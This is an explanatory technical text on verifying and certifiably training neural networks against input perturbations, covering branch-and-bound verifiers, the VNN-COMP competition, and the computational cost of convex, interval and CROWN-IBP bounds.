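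If the bound is still too low, the verifier starts branch and bound. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for weights on the conditions that splitting adds. Suppose the first unit of the example is on and the verifier needs a lower bound on z₁. Substitution gives x₁ + x₂, which can be as low as −2 over the whole ball. But x₁ + x₂ is never negative when the unit is on, so subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) from the expression gives a valid lower bound for any β ≥ 0. Setting β = 1 raises the bound from −2 to 0. The same gradient ascent can tune both α and β, so the verifier needs no linear-programming solver, and a graphics processor can handle many cases in parallel. Cutting planes tighten the bounds further. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can instead pass its activation bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

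With exact arithmetic and unlimited time and memory, branch and bound would settle every question about a ReLU network. In practice it can reach a time or memory limit before finding an answer, so a fixed relaxation can sometimes certify more. Maleki and colleagues compared their cone relaxation with the branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN on certifiably trained networks, allowing α,β-CROWN 120 seconds per property and 12 gigabytes of graphics memory. On an MNIST network trained with interval bounds, the cone relaxation certified 88.33% of 300 images at ε = 0.1 and α,β-CROWN certified 87.33%, a difference of three images. PGD attacks showed that at most 88.67% of the images could be robust, so both results were close to the true figure.

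The limits mattered more for two MNIST networks trained for ε = 0.1 and tested at ε = 0.15. More units became unstable, and α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on both networks. The cone relaxation finished but certified only 8.00% and 7.33% of the images. PGD attacks gave upper bounds on robust accuracy of 32.00% and 34.33%, so the true values are largely unknown.

### The verification competition

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, has compared such tools since 2020 on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem has its own time limit, such as 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier and 100 seconds for a CIFAR-100 network. Participants must fix their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final test sets, which limits how closely they can tune the tools to those tests (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition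 (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and scored 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points. Its team had won four years in a row by 2024 (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*). The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems and scored 2,278.6. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines linear bounds, slope optimisation, branch and bound and other techniques.

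Verifying the aircraft collision-avoidance networks from the *Reluplex* work has become faster. The original runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties within a limit of 116 seconds each.

A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of how much branching contributes. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and stops without branching if these fail. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs against the winner's 1,982. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of branching, because some benchmarks leave out problems that plain CROWN can prove, and because the organisers count SuperSimple as a participant in only 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN in 24.

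Certified networks are no longer always easy to verify. A 2026 benchmark used six of them, for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer. He then chose 60 problems of varied difficulty, including 18 from the unanswered runs. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 problems and Vibecheck settled 33. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as either of them, but no proofs.

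The share of unanswered runs varied by network. For the wider of the two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, it was 1.32% of the test images, so the true robust accuracy is at most 1.32 points above the certified 34.60%. For the wider network at ε = 2/255, it was 14.33%. α,β-CROWN certified 60.28% of the images for that network, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%.

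## Why is training on the bound so much slower than standard training?

Certified training has to recompute the activation bounds ℓ and u and the margin bounds for every example at every step, because the weights change after every batch and the old bounds are no longer valid. Training also processes each image dozens or hundreds of times, whereas a verifier checks each test image only once and can therefore spend minutes on it.

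### The optimiser stays the same

Training on the bound is slower because its loss takes longer to evaluate and differentiate. Otherwise, it uses stochastic gradients just as standard training does. Wong and Kolter trained their handwritten-digit classifier with Adam, a widely used variant of stochastic gradient descent, at its default learning rate and in batches of 50 images. Once the gradient has been computed, updating the weights takes as long as in standard training.

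A pass sends one vector through the network, forwards or backwards, and is a convenient unit of work. Standard training needs one forward pass per example to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. In PGD training with k steps, each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass to find the gradient with respect to the image. The weight update then takes one more of each at the attacked image, for a total of k + 1 forward and k + 1 backward passes. The ten-step attack that De Palma used in 2026 for adversarial training therefore makes each training step take about 11 times as much computation as a standard one.

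Training on a guaranteed bound can take only about three times as long as standard training. *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2021) reports this figure for interval bounds, which add only two forward passes. Training on the convex bound takes far longer, and nearly all of that time is spent computing the activation bounds.

### Where the passes come from

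Once ℓ and u are known for every hidden unit, computing the convex bound for a ten-class problem takes only nine backward passes, one for each rival class. Finding ℓ and u takes much more computation, because each of the thousands of hidden units needs its own pair.

The limits of a hidden unit depend on how sensitive it is to every input coordinate and to every unstable unit in the earlier layers. The formula adds up the absolute values of the input sensitivities, which can't be computed from their plain sum. For example, if a unit has sensitivities 3 and −3 to two pixels, the plain sum is 0, but an attacker who moves both pixels by ε can shift the unit by 6ε.

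Algorithm 1 therefore has to find every sensitivity individually. It sends an identity matrix through the network, with one vector for each input coordinate. Each unstable unit also needs its own vector, starting at that unit's layer, because its triangle adds to the error in only one direction, which depends on the sign of the sensitivity. The constants b enter the formula as a plain sum, so they need only one vector per layer.

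Differentiating the bound then takes a backward pass for each of these forward passes. Wong and Kolter call this the part of their method that scales worst.

### The count for the 2018 digit classifier

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The first convolutional layer of Wong and Kolter's network has 16 channels at half the image's resolution, or 16 × 14 × 14 = 3,136 units. The second has 32 channels at a quarter of the image's resolution, or 32 × 7 × 7 = 1,568 units, and a fully connected layer adds 100, for a total of 4,804 hidden units. The network has 166,406 weights and biases, which is tiny by the standards of image recognition.

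If every hidden unit were unstable, the bound would take 784 + 4,804 = 5,588 forward passes per image. For a batch of 50 images, 279,400 vectors would pass through the network, compared with 50 in standard training.

This worst case somewhat overstates the work, because a pass that starts at a hidden layer skips the layers before it. If we count only the multiplications in the layers that each pass crosses, the 5,588 passes are equivalent to about 4,070 full passes. Wong and Kolter also found that the trained network has few unstable units, which they note makes the bound tighter and reduces the computation it needs. But the 784 passes for the pixels are necessary even if no unit is unstable.

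| Training method | Passes per image in each direction |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 |
| Adversarial training, ten PGD steps | 11 |
| Convex bound on the digit classifier, no unstable units | 784 |
| Convex bound on the digit classifier, all units unstable | 5,588 |

The table leaves out the few extra passes for the constants and the final margins.

### Memory

Backpropagation uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, so a training program has to store them until the backward pass ends. In standard training these are mainly the activations. The digit classifier has 4,804 of them per image, which take up about 19 kilobytes at four bytes each.

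Training on the convex bound has to keep whole tables of sensitivities. The table for a layer has one column for each of its units and one row for each pixel and each earlier unstable unit. With every unit unstable, the sizes are as follows:

| Layer | Rows | Columns | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 784 | 3,136 | 2.46 million |
| Second convolutional | 3,920 | 1,568 | 6.15 million |
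| Fully connected | 5,488 | 100 | 0.55 million |
| Output | 5,588 | 10 | 0.06 million |

That is about 9.2 million numbers, or 37 megabytes, for one image, and 1.8 gigabytes for a batch of 50. Even with no unstable units, the batch would take about 0.75 gigabytes. These estimates fit Wong and colleagues' recollection that training this network took hours and gigabytes of memory.

Certifying a finished network takes less memory than training it because no gradient is needed, so a program can discard each table as soon as it has the next one. The passes are still needed, including for the test-time flag from Corollary 2. An ordinary prediction for a digit takes one forward pass, but checking whether it is certified takes at least 784.

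Convolutional layers add another inefficiency. The first layer of the digit classifier applies the same 256 weights at every position of the image, and graphics processors have fast routines for this. The layer's table of sensitivities has 2.46 million entries, about 98% of them zero, because each unit sees only a 4 × 4 patch of pixels. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, point out that graphics processors have no efficient operation for combining two convolutions with a relaxed ReLU layer between them. Existing programs either wrote out at least one of the convolutions as a full matrix or used sparse matrices, and both used the hardware inefficiently.

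### Quadratic growth

In a larger network, computing the bound takes more passes, and each pass takes longer. Suppose a convolutional network has d inputs and H hidden units, and each unit reads a fixed number of values from the layer before. One pass then takes work proportional to H. The bound requires up to d + H passes, so the total work is proportional to H(d + H). If both d and H double, a step of standard training takes twice as long, while a step on the convex bound takes four times as long.

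In fully connected layers, each pass gets expensive even faster. Zhang and colleagues consider a network with L layers of n units each and a small number of classes, n_L. A forward pass takes on the order of Ln² multiplications, and the convex bound takes on the order of

Ln²(Ln + n_L).

The factor in brackets is the slowdown. The term n_L comes from the final margins, and the much larger term Ln, roughly the number of units in the network, comes from the activation bounds.

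In a network with 1,000 inputs, five hidden layers of 1,000 units and ten classes, one forward pass takes about 5 million multiplications. Bounding the ten outputs takes about 50 million once all the activation bounds are known. Bounding the hidden layers takes up to 10 billion, or 2,000 times as many as the forward pass. Doubling the number of inputs and the width of every layer would require four times as many multiplications for the forward pass and eight times as many for the hidden-layer bounds.

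Wong and colleagues measured the time and memory needed to compute the full bound for a single convolutional layer, using MNIST-sized images processed one at a time. Both rose quadratically as they added filters, and at roughly 50,000 hidden units a Titan X graphics card ran out of memory. A square table with 50,000 rows and columns takes 10 of the card's 12 gigabytes. Their residual network for CIFAR-10 has 107,496 hidden units, so they had to train it on an estimate of the bound. They describe MNIST as the only dataset in their experiments on which training with the full bound was easy.

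The method was much less practical for ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs. Classifiers usually receive its images as 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, so each image would need 150,528 passes, one per input coordinate, before any passes for unstable units. The identity matrix alone would fill about 91 gigabytes, and the training set has nearly 1.3 million images. Wong and Kolter called this "completely infeasible" and suggested compressing the image early in the network or estimating the bound from random projections.

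### The measured slowdown

Wong and Kolter took about 5 hours to train the digit classifier for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) on one Titan X. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so each image took about 3 milliseconds per epoch. They estimated that this was 100 to 1,000 times as long as standard training, which would have taken between 18 seconds and 3 minutes for the same number of epochs.

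Judging by the number of passes, training on the bound should take at least 784 times as long as standard training, near the top of that range. The real factor may be smaller because a graphics card processes many vectors in parallel. A standard batch of 50 small images leaves most of the card idle, so sending 100 times as many vectors through it takes less than 100 times as long.

Later papers give similar figures. Zhang and colleagues write that methods based on linear relaxations can slow training by a factor of hundreds, depending on the architecture. Boopathy and colleagues write that training takes more than 100 times as long as standard training, but they cite Wong and Kolter for this, so it is not an independent measurement. The slowdown increases with the number of inputs and unstable units, so no single factor holds for all networks.

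### Why ε has to grow gradually

Certified training also tends to need more steps than standard training, partly because it often fails if it starts at the target radius instead of a smaller one.

When Wong and Kolter trained the digit classifier at ε = 0.1 from the beginning, some runs got stuck, depending on the random initial weights. All the failed runs they observed succeeded when they started at ε = 0.05 and raised it in equal steps to 0.1 over the first 50 epochs. For the house numbers in SVHN, they raised ε from 0.001 to 0.01 over the same period.

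A likely reason is that, at the full radius, an untrained network can lower its loss bound most easily by giving every class the same score, whatever the image. Random weights leave many units unstable, so the bound is loose. If all nine margin bounds of a ten-class network are −10, for example, the loss bound is log(1 + 9e¹⁰), or about 12.2. With equal scores, the margins are 0 and the loss is log 10, or about 2.3. Shrinking the weights towards zero would therefore lower the loss bound a great deal without helping the network tell digits apart.

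When ε = 0, the perturbation ball is a single point, no unit is unstable, and the loss bound equals the ordinary loss. When ε is small, the bound is still close to the ordinary loss, so the gradient mostly pushes the network toward correct classification. If ε then rises slowly, the network can learn to keep its units stable while the triangles are still small.

During this phase, error can rise even when training is working. In the SVHN run, the errors measured at the current ε climbed steadily after the first few epochs because the task kept getting harder. Over the same period, the certified error at the final radius of 0.01, which Wong and Kolter tracked separately on the test set, fell steadily.

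A gradual start matters even more with interval bounds, because they are very loose for an untrained network. Zhang and colleagues report that training purely on interval bounds often diverges. The usual remedy is to increase ε on a schedule and include some of the ordinary loss. Boopathy and colleagues began their CIFAR-10 runs with 5,000 steps at ε = 0, then raised ε linearly over the next 50,000. They note that such schedules have many settings and can need careful tuning, and trying each setting requires another training run.

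Adversarial training has less of this problem because it uses no relaxation that could inflate the loss. De Palma raises ε gradually for the certified networks but does not describe doing so for the adversarially trained ones.

### How many epochs certified training takes

De Palma's 2026 experiments let us separate the time per epoch from the number of epochs. The certified networks in the table below were trained with CC-IBP, which combines the margins at an attacked image with interval bounds and so avoids the passes that the convex bound requires. The other networks have nearly the same architecture and were trained adversarially with ten PGD steps. In De Palma's main experiments, they are the teachers whose internal features a certified network learns to imitate. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The seconds per epoch are the total training time divided by the number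 of epochs, with all times measured on the same model of graphics card.

| Dataset | ε | Certified: epochs | of which raising ε | Certified: seconds per epoch | Teacher: epochs | Teacher: seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 160 | 80 | 98 | 30 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 260 | 80 | 62 | 30 | 74 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 160 | 80 | 328 | 100 | 347 |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 80 | 20 | 3,869 | 30 | 3,630 |

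On CIFAR-10, the certified networks take about seven times as long to train as their teachers, almost entirely because they need more epochs. Each epoch of this kind of certified training takes about as long as an epoch of adversarial training. The certified schedule begins with one epoch of standard training. For a target radius of ε = 2/255, the network starts training at that radius only halfway through the schedule. After ε reaches its target, De Palma trains for another 80 to 180 epochs on CIFAR-10 and lowers the learning rate twice.

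The table also shows that the number of forward passes is an imperfect guide to training time. For ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CC-IBP uses a one-step attack, so a training step takes about four forward passes: one for the attack, one for the attacked image and two for the interval bounds. The teacher needs eleven passes per step, but its epochs take only about 20% longer.

Some earlier schedules were far longer. Gowal and colleagues trained their interval-bound networks for CIFAR-10 for 3,200 epochs in batches of 1,600 images. Boopathy and colleagues found this computationally infeasible and used 350 epochs with batches of 50, which Gowal and colleagues had also tested. The long schedule makes fewer weight updates, about 100,000 instead of 350,000, but processes nine times as many images. According to Boopathy and colleagues, it reached a certified accuracy of 32.04% at ε = 8/255, compared with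 28.30% for the short schedule.

### Why exact verification would be slower still

Wong and Kolter stress that their method, though slow, is not combinatorial. Each additional unstable unit adds one vector to send through the later layers, and the program can calculate the total in advance from the size of the network and the number of unstable units. If a network with n unstable units doubles in size, the work for the convex bound grows about fourfold, while the maximum number of on/off cases for an exact verifier grows from 2ⁿ to 2²ⁿ. Better hardware and faster approximations can make a polynomial-time method practical for larger networks, but Wong and Kolter saw little prospect of that for integer programming or satisfiability solvers.

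Even a modern exact verifier would be very slow inside the training loop, judging by De Palma's measurements. For the CC-IBP network at ε = 2/255, branch and bound would take an estimated 70,890 seconds for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or about 7 seconds per image, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. Training that network for 160 epochs means processing 8 million images, counting repeats. At 7 seconds each, verification alone would take about 1.8 years on the same machine, while the actual training took less than five hours.

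Even this estimate is optimistic. Branch and bound can stop once it has determined whether the lowest margin is positive, but computing a training loss requires the value of that margin. The 7 seconds also come from a finished network that had been trained to be easy to verify, and the network would be harder to verify during most of training.

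## How was the cost of training brought down?

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers made certified training faster. They reduced the computation in each training step, at first by estimating the convex bound and later by replacing most of it with interval arithmetic. They also found ways to train in far fewer epochs.

### Random projections

The exact convex bound is expensive because it adds up absolute sensitivities, which forces the program to compute every sensitivity separately. In 2018, Wong and colleagues got around this with a property of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If R₁ to Rₙ are independent standard Cauchy numbers and a₁ to aₙ are fixed, the sum

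a₁R₁ + a₂R₂ + … + aₙRₙ

has the same distribution as a single standard Cauchy number multiplied by |a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|. A standard Cauchy number lies between −1 and 1 exactly half the time, so the median size of the random sum is the sum of the absolute values.

In the earlier example of a unit with sensitivities 3 and −3, the absolute values add up to 6. The random quantity 3R₁ − 3R₂ varies widely from draw to draw, but its absolute value is above 6 half the time, so the median of many draws is close to 6. An average would not work, because the Cauchy distribution has no finite mean.

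The estimate replaces the identity matrix of Algorithm 1 with a few random vectors:

1. Fill r vectors with Cauchy numbers, one number for each input coordinate.
2. Send them through the layers as Algorithm 1 does. The passes are linear, so each vector reaches a unit as a random weighted sum of that unit's sensitivities to the input.
3. For each unit, take the median absolute value of the r results. This estimates ‖ν̂₁‖₁.
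4. At each hidden layer, start r more random vectors, with each entry multiplied by the lower limit ℓ of its unit, or by zero if the unit is stable. Add one ordinary vector that contains the same multipliers.

The ordinary vector is there because an unstable unit loosens the bound only if its ν is positive. Since [ν]₊ = (|ν| + ν)/2 and ℓ is negative,

Σ ℓ[ν]₊ = ½(−Σ|ℓν| + Σℓν).

The random vectors estimate the sum of absolute values, and the ordinary vector gives the plain sum exactly.

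For the 2018 digit classifier, which has three hidden layers, 50 projections require 4 × 50 + 3 = 203 vectors per image. The exact bound requires between 784 and 5,588 vectors, depending on how many units are unstable. The number of random vectors depends on the number of layers but not on their width, so doubling the width of a convolutional layer's output only doubles the work. In Wong and colleagues' single-layer test, the exact method ran out of memory at about 50,000 hidden units, while random projections took less than a second with 4.2 million. Backpropagation also uses less memory, since the gradient flows only through the entries that supplied the medians.

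These median estimates are noisy. For large r, their typical relative error is about π/(2√r), which is 22% for 50 projections and roughly 50% for 10. Because an estimate can be too low, the training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. This does not weaken the final certificates, because a program can compute the exact bound after training.

Training works well despite the noise. With only 10 projections, the digit classifier reached a test error comparable to that of one trained on the exact bound. Each epoch took less than a minute on a GTX 1080 Ti and used less than 700 megabytes of memory.

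Random projections can also produce certificates that hold with high probability, but this takes a lot of computation for a small network. On the digit classifier, 6,572 estimates must all be high enough. For 99% confidence, Wong and colleagues would make ten estimates of each quantity, using 200 projections for each estimate, then take the largest and add 28%. This takes about 6,000 random vectors, more than the exact bound needs on that network.

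Most of the experiments used 50 projections. On unspecified hardware, an epoch took 74 seconds for the small MNIST network and 1,685 seconds for a residual network (one with skip connections) on CIFAR-10. At 60 epochs, training would take about 74 minutes and 28 hours, respectively. The exact bound had taken about 180 seconds per epoch for the digit classifier, so the saving on a small network is modest.

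Training time grew somewhat faster than the number of hidden units. The MNIST residual network has 17 times as many units as the small network but took 29 times as long per epoch, probably in part because every additional layer starts its own set of random vectors. Even so, the method made much larger networks trainable. The residual network reached a certified error of 46.11% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, compared with the previous best of 80%.

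### Cascades

The larger networks did not use all of their capacity. The convex bound penalises large weights, and Wong and colleagues found that many filters shrank to zero during training. They therefore trained several networks in sequence, which they called a cascade:

1. Train a network on the whole training set.
2. Remove the examples that it certifies.
3. Train the next network on the remaining examples, and repeat.

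At test time, the cascade tries the networks in the same order and returns the prediction of the first one that certifies the input. If none does, the input gets no certificate.

| Task | ε | Network | Single: certified error | Single: ordinary error | Cascade: certified error | Cascade: ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | small | 4.99% | 1.37% | 3.13% | 3.13% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | large | 3.67% | 1.08% | 3.42% | 3.18% |
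| MNIST | 0.3 | small | 43.10% | 14.87% | 33.64% | 33.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | small | 52.75% | 38.91% | 39.35% | 39.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | residual | 46.11% | 31.72% | 36.41% | 35.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | residual | 78.22% | 71.33% | 70.95% | 70.77% |

Cascades lowered the certified error in every row but usually raised the ordinary error. The ordinary error more than doubled on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and fell only in the last row, where the single network already misclassified most unperturbed images. A cascade also multiplies the computation, because it requires several training runs and, for many inputs, several certification attempts.

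The cascade's guarantee also has a gap, because an attacker can change which network makes the prediction. Suppose inputs are single numbers and ε = 1. The first network predicts "dog" above 0 and "cat" below 0, and the second always predicts "cat". The input 0.5, whose true class is "cat", is too close to the first network's boundary to be certified, so the second network is used and certifies "cat". If an attacker moves the input to 1.2, it is more than 1 from the boundary, so the first network certifies "dog" and the cascade returns the wrong class. The cascade's certified error, unlike a single network's, is therefore not a proven upper limit on its error under attack.

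### Training on interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs no tables of sensitivities, because it tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each unit. Zhang and colleagues credit Mirman, Gehr and Vechev with showing in 2018 that training on such bounds could scale to much larger networks than other certified methods of the time. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues obtained much better results with a different loss, a tighter treatment of the last layer and a carefully designed training schedule.

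Their loss is a mixture,

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (loss at the interval bounds on the scores),

where κ starts at 1 and falls to ½ or 0. Over the same period, ε rises from 0 to its training value, which may exceed the radius at which the finished network has to be robust. For CIFAR-10 the excess was 10%. For MNIST, they trained at ε = 0.4 to get their best results at 0.2 and 0.3.

In tests on MNIST at ε = 0.4, every network failed to train without the gradual rise in ε. None exceeded 11.35% accuracy, the score a network gets by answering "1" for every image in the test set. For the smallest network, using cross-entropy and merging the last layer with the margins lowered the certified error by a combined 5.15 percentage points.

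On a small MNIST network and a Titan Xp card, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with standard training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. That is 2.3 times as long, less than the factor of about three expected from the number of forward passes. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5 seconds, so in this test training with a guaranteed bound was faster than training against an attack. Training with 50 random projections took 2 minutes.

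The savings allowed much larger networks. With random projections, Gowal and colleagues could train nothing larger than their medium-sized network, which has 47,000 hidden units on CIFAR-10. With IBP, they trained networks of 230,000 units on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million on ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The ImageNet network had a certified error of 93.87% at ε = 1/255 and misclassified 84.04% of unperturbed images. These results are poor, though better than the 99.9% error expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, and nobody had certified a network on ImageNet before.

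On smaller images, IBP often gave lower certified error as well as needing less computation. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, its certified error was 8.05%, compared with 26.92% for random projections when the same team trained both. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP lowered the best published certified error from 78.22% to 67.96%. It did worse only on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, with 49.98% compared with 46.11% for Wong and colleagues' residual network.

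Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal's team that the 67.96% certified error required an extra adversarial loss, computed with PGD, during training. Without that loss, the certified error was 72.91%, which is still lower than with random projections but by a smaller margin.

Each training step took little computation, but the full run on CIFAR-10 still took a lot, with 3,200 epochs on 32 cores of Google's tensor processing units, chips designed for machine learning. Interval bounds are loosest at the start of training, so a natural next step was to use a tighter bound during that phase.

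### CROWN-IBP

CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses interval arithmetic for the limits of the hidden units, the expensive part of the convex bound, and a linear relaxation for the final margins:

1. Compute ℓ and u for every hidden unit by interval arithmetic, along with interval bounds on the margins.
2. Use these limits to enclose each unstable ReLU between two lines, with the adaptive lower slope of CROWN.
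3. Send one vector per rival class backwards from the output to the input, which gives a second set of margin bounds.
4. Take a weighted average of the two sets and insert it into the loss.

The weighted average is still a valid lower bound because both of the bounds it combines are valid. The weight β on the backward-pass bounds starts at 1 and usually falls to 0 as ε rises, so the later epochs are ordinary IBP training and skip steps 2 and 3. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, β stays at 1 because the linear relaxation gives better networks there.

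In the earlier example, CROWN-IBP bounds the third hidden unit, z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 2.5), more tightly than interval arithmetic but less tightly than using the convex bound throughout. The unit is actually off for every input. Suppose the margin is 1.3 − z₃. Interval arithmetic gives z₃ an upper limit of 1.5, so the lowest margin is −0.2 and the proof fails. CROWN-IBP starts with the same limits for the unit, but its backward pass keeps the connection to x₁ and x₂. This lowers the upper limit on z₃ to 1.125, which leaves a margin of at least 0.175 and proves robustness. If the hidden limits also came from the convex bound, z₃ would be at most 0.5 and the margin at least 0.8.

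For L layers of n units each and n_L classes, CROWN-IBP takes on the order of Ln²n_L multiplications, without the extra term that accounts for most of the convex bound's multiplications. In the earlier example with five hidden layers of 1,000 units, it takes about 10 million for the intervals and 50 million for the margins, which is 12 times as many as a forward pass. The convex bound takes up to 2,000 times as many as a forward pass.

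The backward pass also suits graphics processors better than the convex bound does. It begins with the small matrix of the last layer, so the program can apply each convolution using the same transposed operation as backpropagation, without writing the convolution out as a full matrix.

Zhang and colleagues timed complete training runs on an RTX 2080 Ti. Training one MNIST network took 17 minutes with IBP, 61 minutes with CROWN-IBP and almost 45 hours with 50 random projections. Across networks, CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP. This is well below the factor of nine expected from the number of rival classes, partly because many epochs skip the backward pass and partly because the pass uses more of the GPU's capacity.

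CROWN-IBP lowered the certified error on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 to 66.94%, compared with 70.81% for the best IBP run on the same network in the same paper. At ε = 2/255, its certified error was 46.03%, level with that of the residual network trained with random projections, and its ordinary error was about three points lower (28.48% against 31.72%). Training also became more dependable. In one comparison of eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, the worst certified error was 97.93% with IBP and 76.66% with CROWN-IBP.

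### Loss fusion

CROWN-IBP still passes one vector backward through the network for each rival class. That means nine vectors for CIFAR-10, 199 for TinyImageNet and 999 for ImageNet. Xu, Shi and colleagues removed this dependence on the number of classes in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) by bounding the loss itself instead of the margins, a technique they call loss fusion.

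The cross-entropy loss is log S, where

S = 1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ)

and mⱼ is the margin against class j. Interval arithmetic supplies a lower and an upper limit for each margin. The function exp(−m) is convex, so between these limits it never rises above the straight line that joins its two endpoints. If each exponential gives way to its line, S has an upper bound that is a single linear function of the margins. A program can send the coefficients of that function backwards as one vector, however many classes there are, and then take the logarithm of the result.

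Loss fusion can also tighten the bound. In the earlier example with margins 1.5 + x and 1.5 − x, where x lies between −1 and 1, bounding each class separately gave a loss of 0.79 instead of the true 0.52. Each margin lies between 0.5 and 2.5, so the two lines are

exp(−m₁) ≤ 0.344 − 0.262x,  exp(−m₂) ≤ 0.344 + 0.262x.

When the program adds them, x cancels, so S is at most 1.689 and the loss is at most 0.52. This bound on the loss is exact. Xu and colleagues proved that, for the same limits on the margins, the fused bound is never looser than the loss computed from the separate lower limits.

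On four GTX 1080 Ti cards, two of the four CIFAR-10 networks ran out of memory without loss fusion, and the other two took 4.7 and 9.0 times as long per epoch as standard training. With loss fusion, all four fitted in memory and took 2.8 to 4.1 times as long. On TinyImageNet, none of the networks fitted in memory without loss fusion, and with it training took 2.9 to 4.8 times as long as standard training. Memory use on the two datasets was 2.3 to 4.2 times that of standard training.

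On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best certified error improved only slightly, to 66.62%. The larger gain was in the number of classes the method could handle. At ε = 1/255, the best TinyImageNet network had a certified error of 84.14%, and a network for ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels reached 91.27%, compared with 93.87% for Gowal and colleagues. The method's software also derives the bounds automatically for any network written in PyTorch, a common deep-learning library, which made it possible to train more complicated designs than earlier teams had used.

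### Shorter schedules

By 2020, a step of certified training took only a few times as long as a standard step, but the schedules were still very long. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, note that Xu's team trained a CIFAR-10 network for 2,000 epochs. Of these, 900 were warm-up, the phase that starts with the ordinary loss and then raises ε to its target. Shi's team traced the need for a long warm-up to two problems in IBP training and addressed both.

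One problem is that interval bounds explode in an untrained network. Suppose each unit in a layer reads n values, and the weights are random and symmetric around zero. An interval's width at the unit's input is the sum of the incoming widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight, and the ReLU then halves the width on average. From one layer to the next, the expected width therefore changes by a factor of

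(n/2) × (average size of a weight).

Common initialisation methods keep the size of ordinary activations stable but let the intervals widen. With the widely used Xavier initialisation, each layer widens them by a factor of √n/4. For a convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters and 128 input channels, n = 1,152 and the factor is about 8.5. Six such layers would widen the intervals about 370,000 times. For one fully connected layer in Shi and colleagues' experiments, with n = 32,768, the factor was 45.

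They instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average size of a weight is then 2/n and the factor is 1, so the intervals keep the same width on average. They think the long warm-up in earlier methods was partly a slow search for a better starting point.

The other problem is that training on interval bounds tends to switch units off, because a unit that is off over the whole ball outputs exactly zero and its interval has no width after the ReLU. A shorter warm-up makes this worse. A unit that is always off contributes nothing to the classification and passes no gradient back to earlier layers, so the network loses capacity it may never recover.

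Shi and colleagues counter this with batch normalisation after every linear or convolutional layer. It centres each unit's values near zero, so fewer units are always off. Earlier IBP networks had used it in only some layers or not at all. The same centring loosened the convex bound, but for IBP the benefit of keeping units active outweighs this. Batch normalisation also rescales the intervals, which interferes with the new initialisation. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, although the initialisation still had an effect in their tests.

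During the warm-up, they also add regularisers, extra terms in the loss that penalise overly loose bounds and an uneven balance between units that are on and units that are off.

With all three changes, plain IBP reached a certified error of 65.03% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 after 160 epochs, including warm-up. On TinyImageNet at ε = 1/255, it reached 82.36% after 80 epochs. Both errors were lower than those of earlier methods on the same architecture, even though each step used the bound that takes the least computation. Shi and colleagues reported that total training time fell by a factor of 20 to 60. The shorter schedule alone accounts for a factor of 12.5 relative to Xu's 2,000 epochs and 20 relative to the 3,200 epochs of Zhang's team, and faster steps presumably account for much of the rest. Schedules of similar length were still in use in 2026, when De Palma's CIFAR-10 networks trained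 for 160 to 260 epochs.

### Costs relative to standard training

The table gives each method's training time relative to standard training on the same network and hardware. Except for the estimate in the first row, the figures are for one epoch, so they exclude the extra epochs that certified training needs. The table omits the 20- to 60-fold reduction because that is a comparison between certified methods. Ratios measured on different networks and hardware are only roughly comparable.

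| Training method | Network and task | Hardware | What the figure counts | Multiple of standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact convex bound | Digit classifier, MNIST | One Titan X | Wong and Kolter's estimate for a run of equal length | 100–1,000 |
| Convex bound, 50 random projections | Small network, MNIST | Titan Xp | Time per epoch, Gowal and colleagues | 80 |
| Adversarial training, seven PGD steps (no certificate) | Small network, MNIST | Titan Xp | Time per epoch, Gowal and colleagues | 5.7 |
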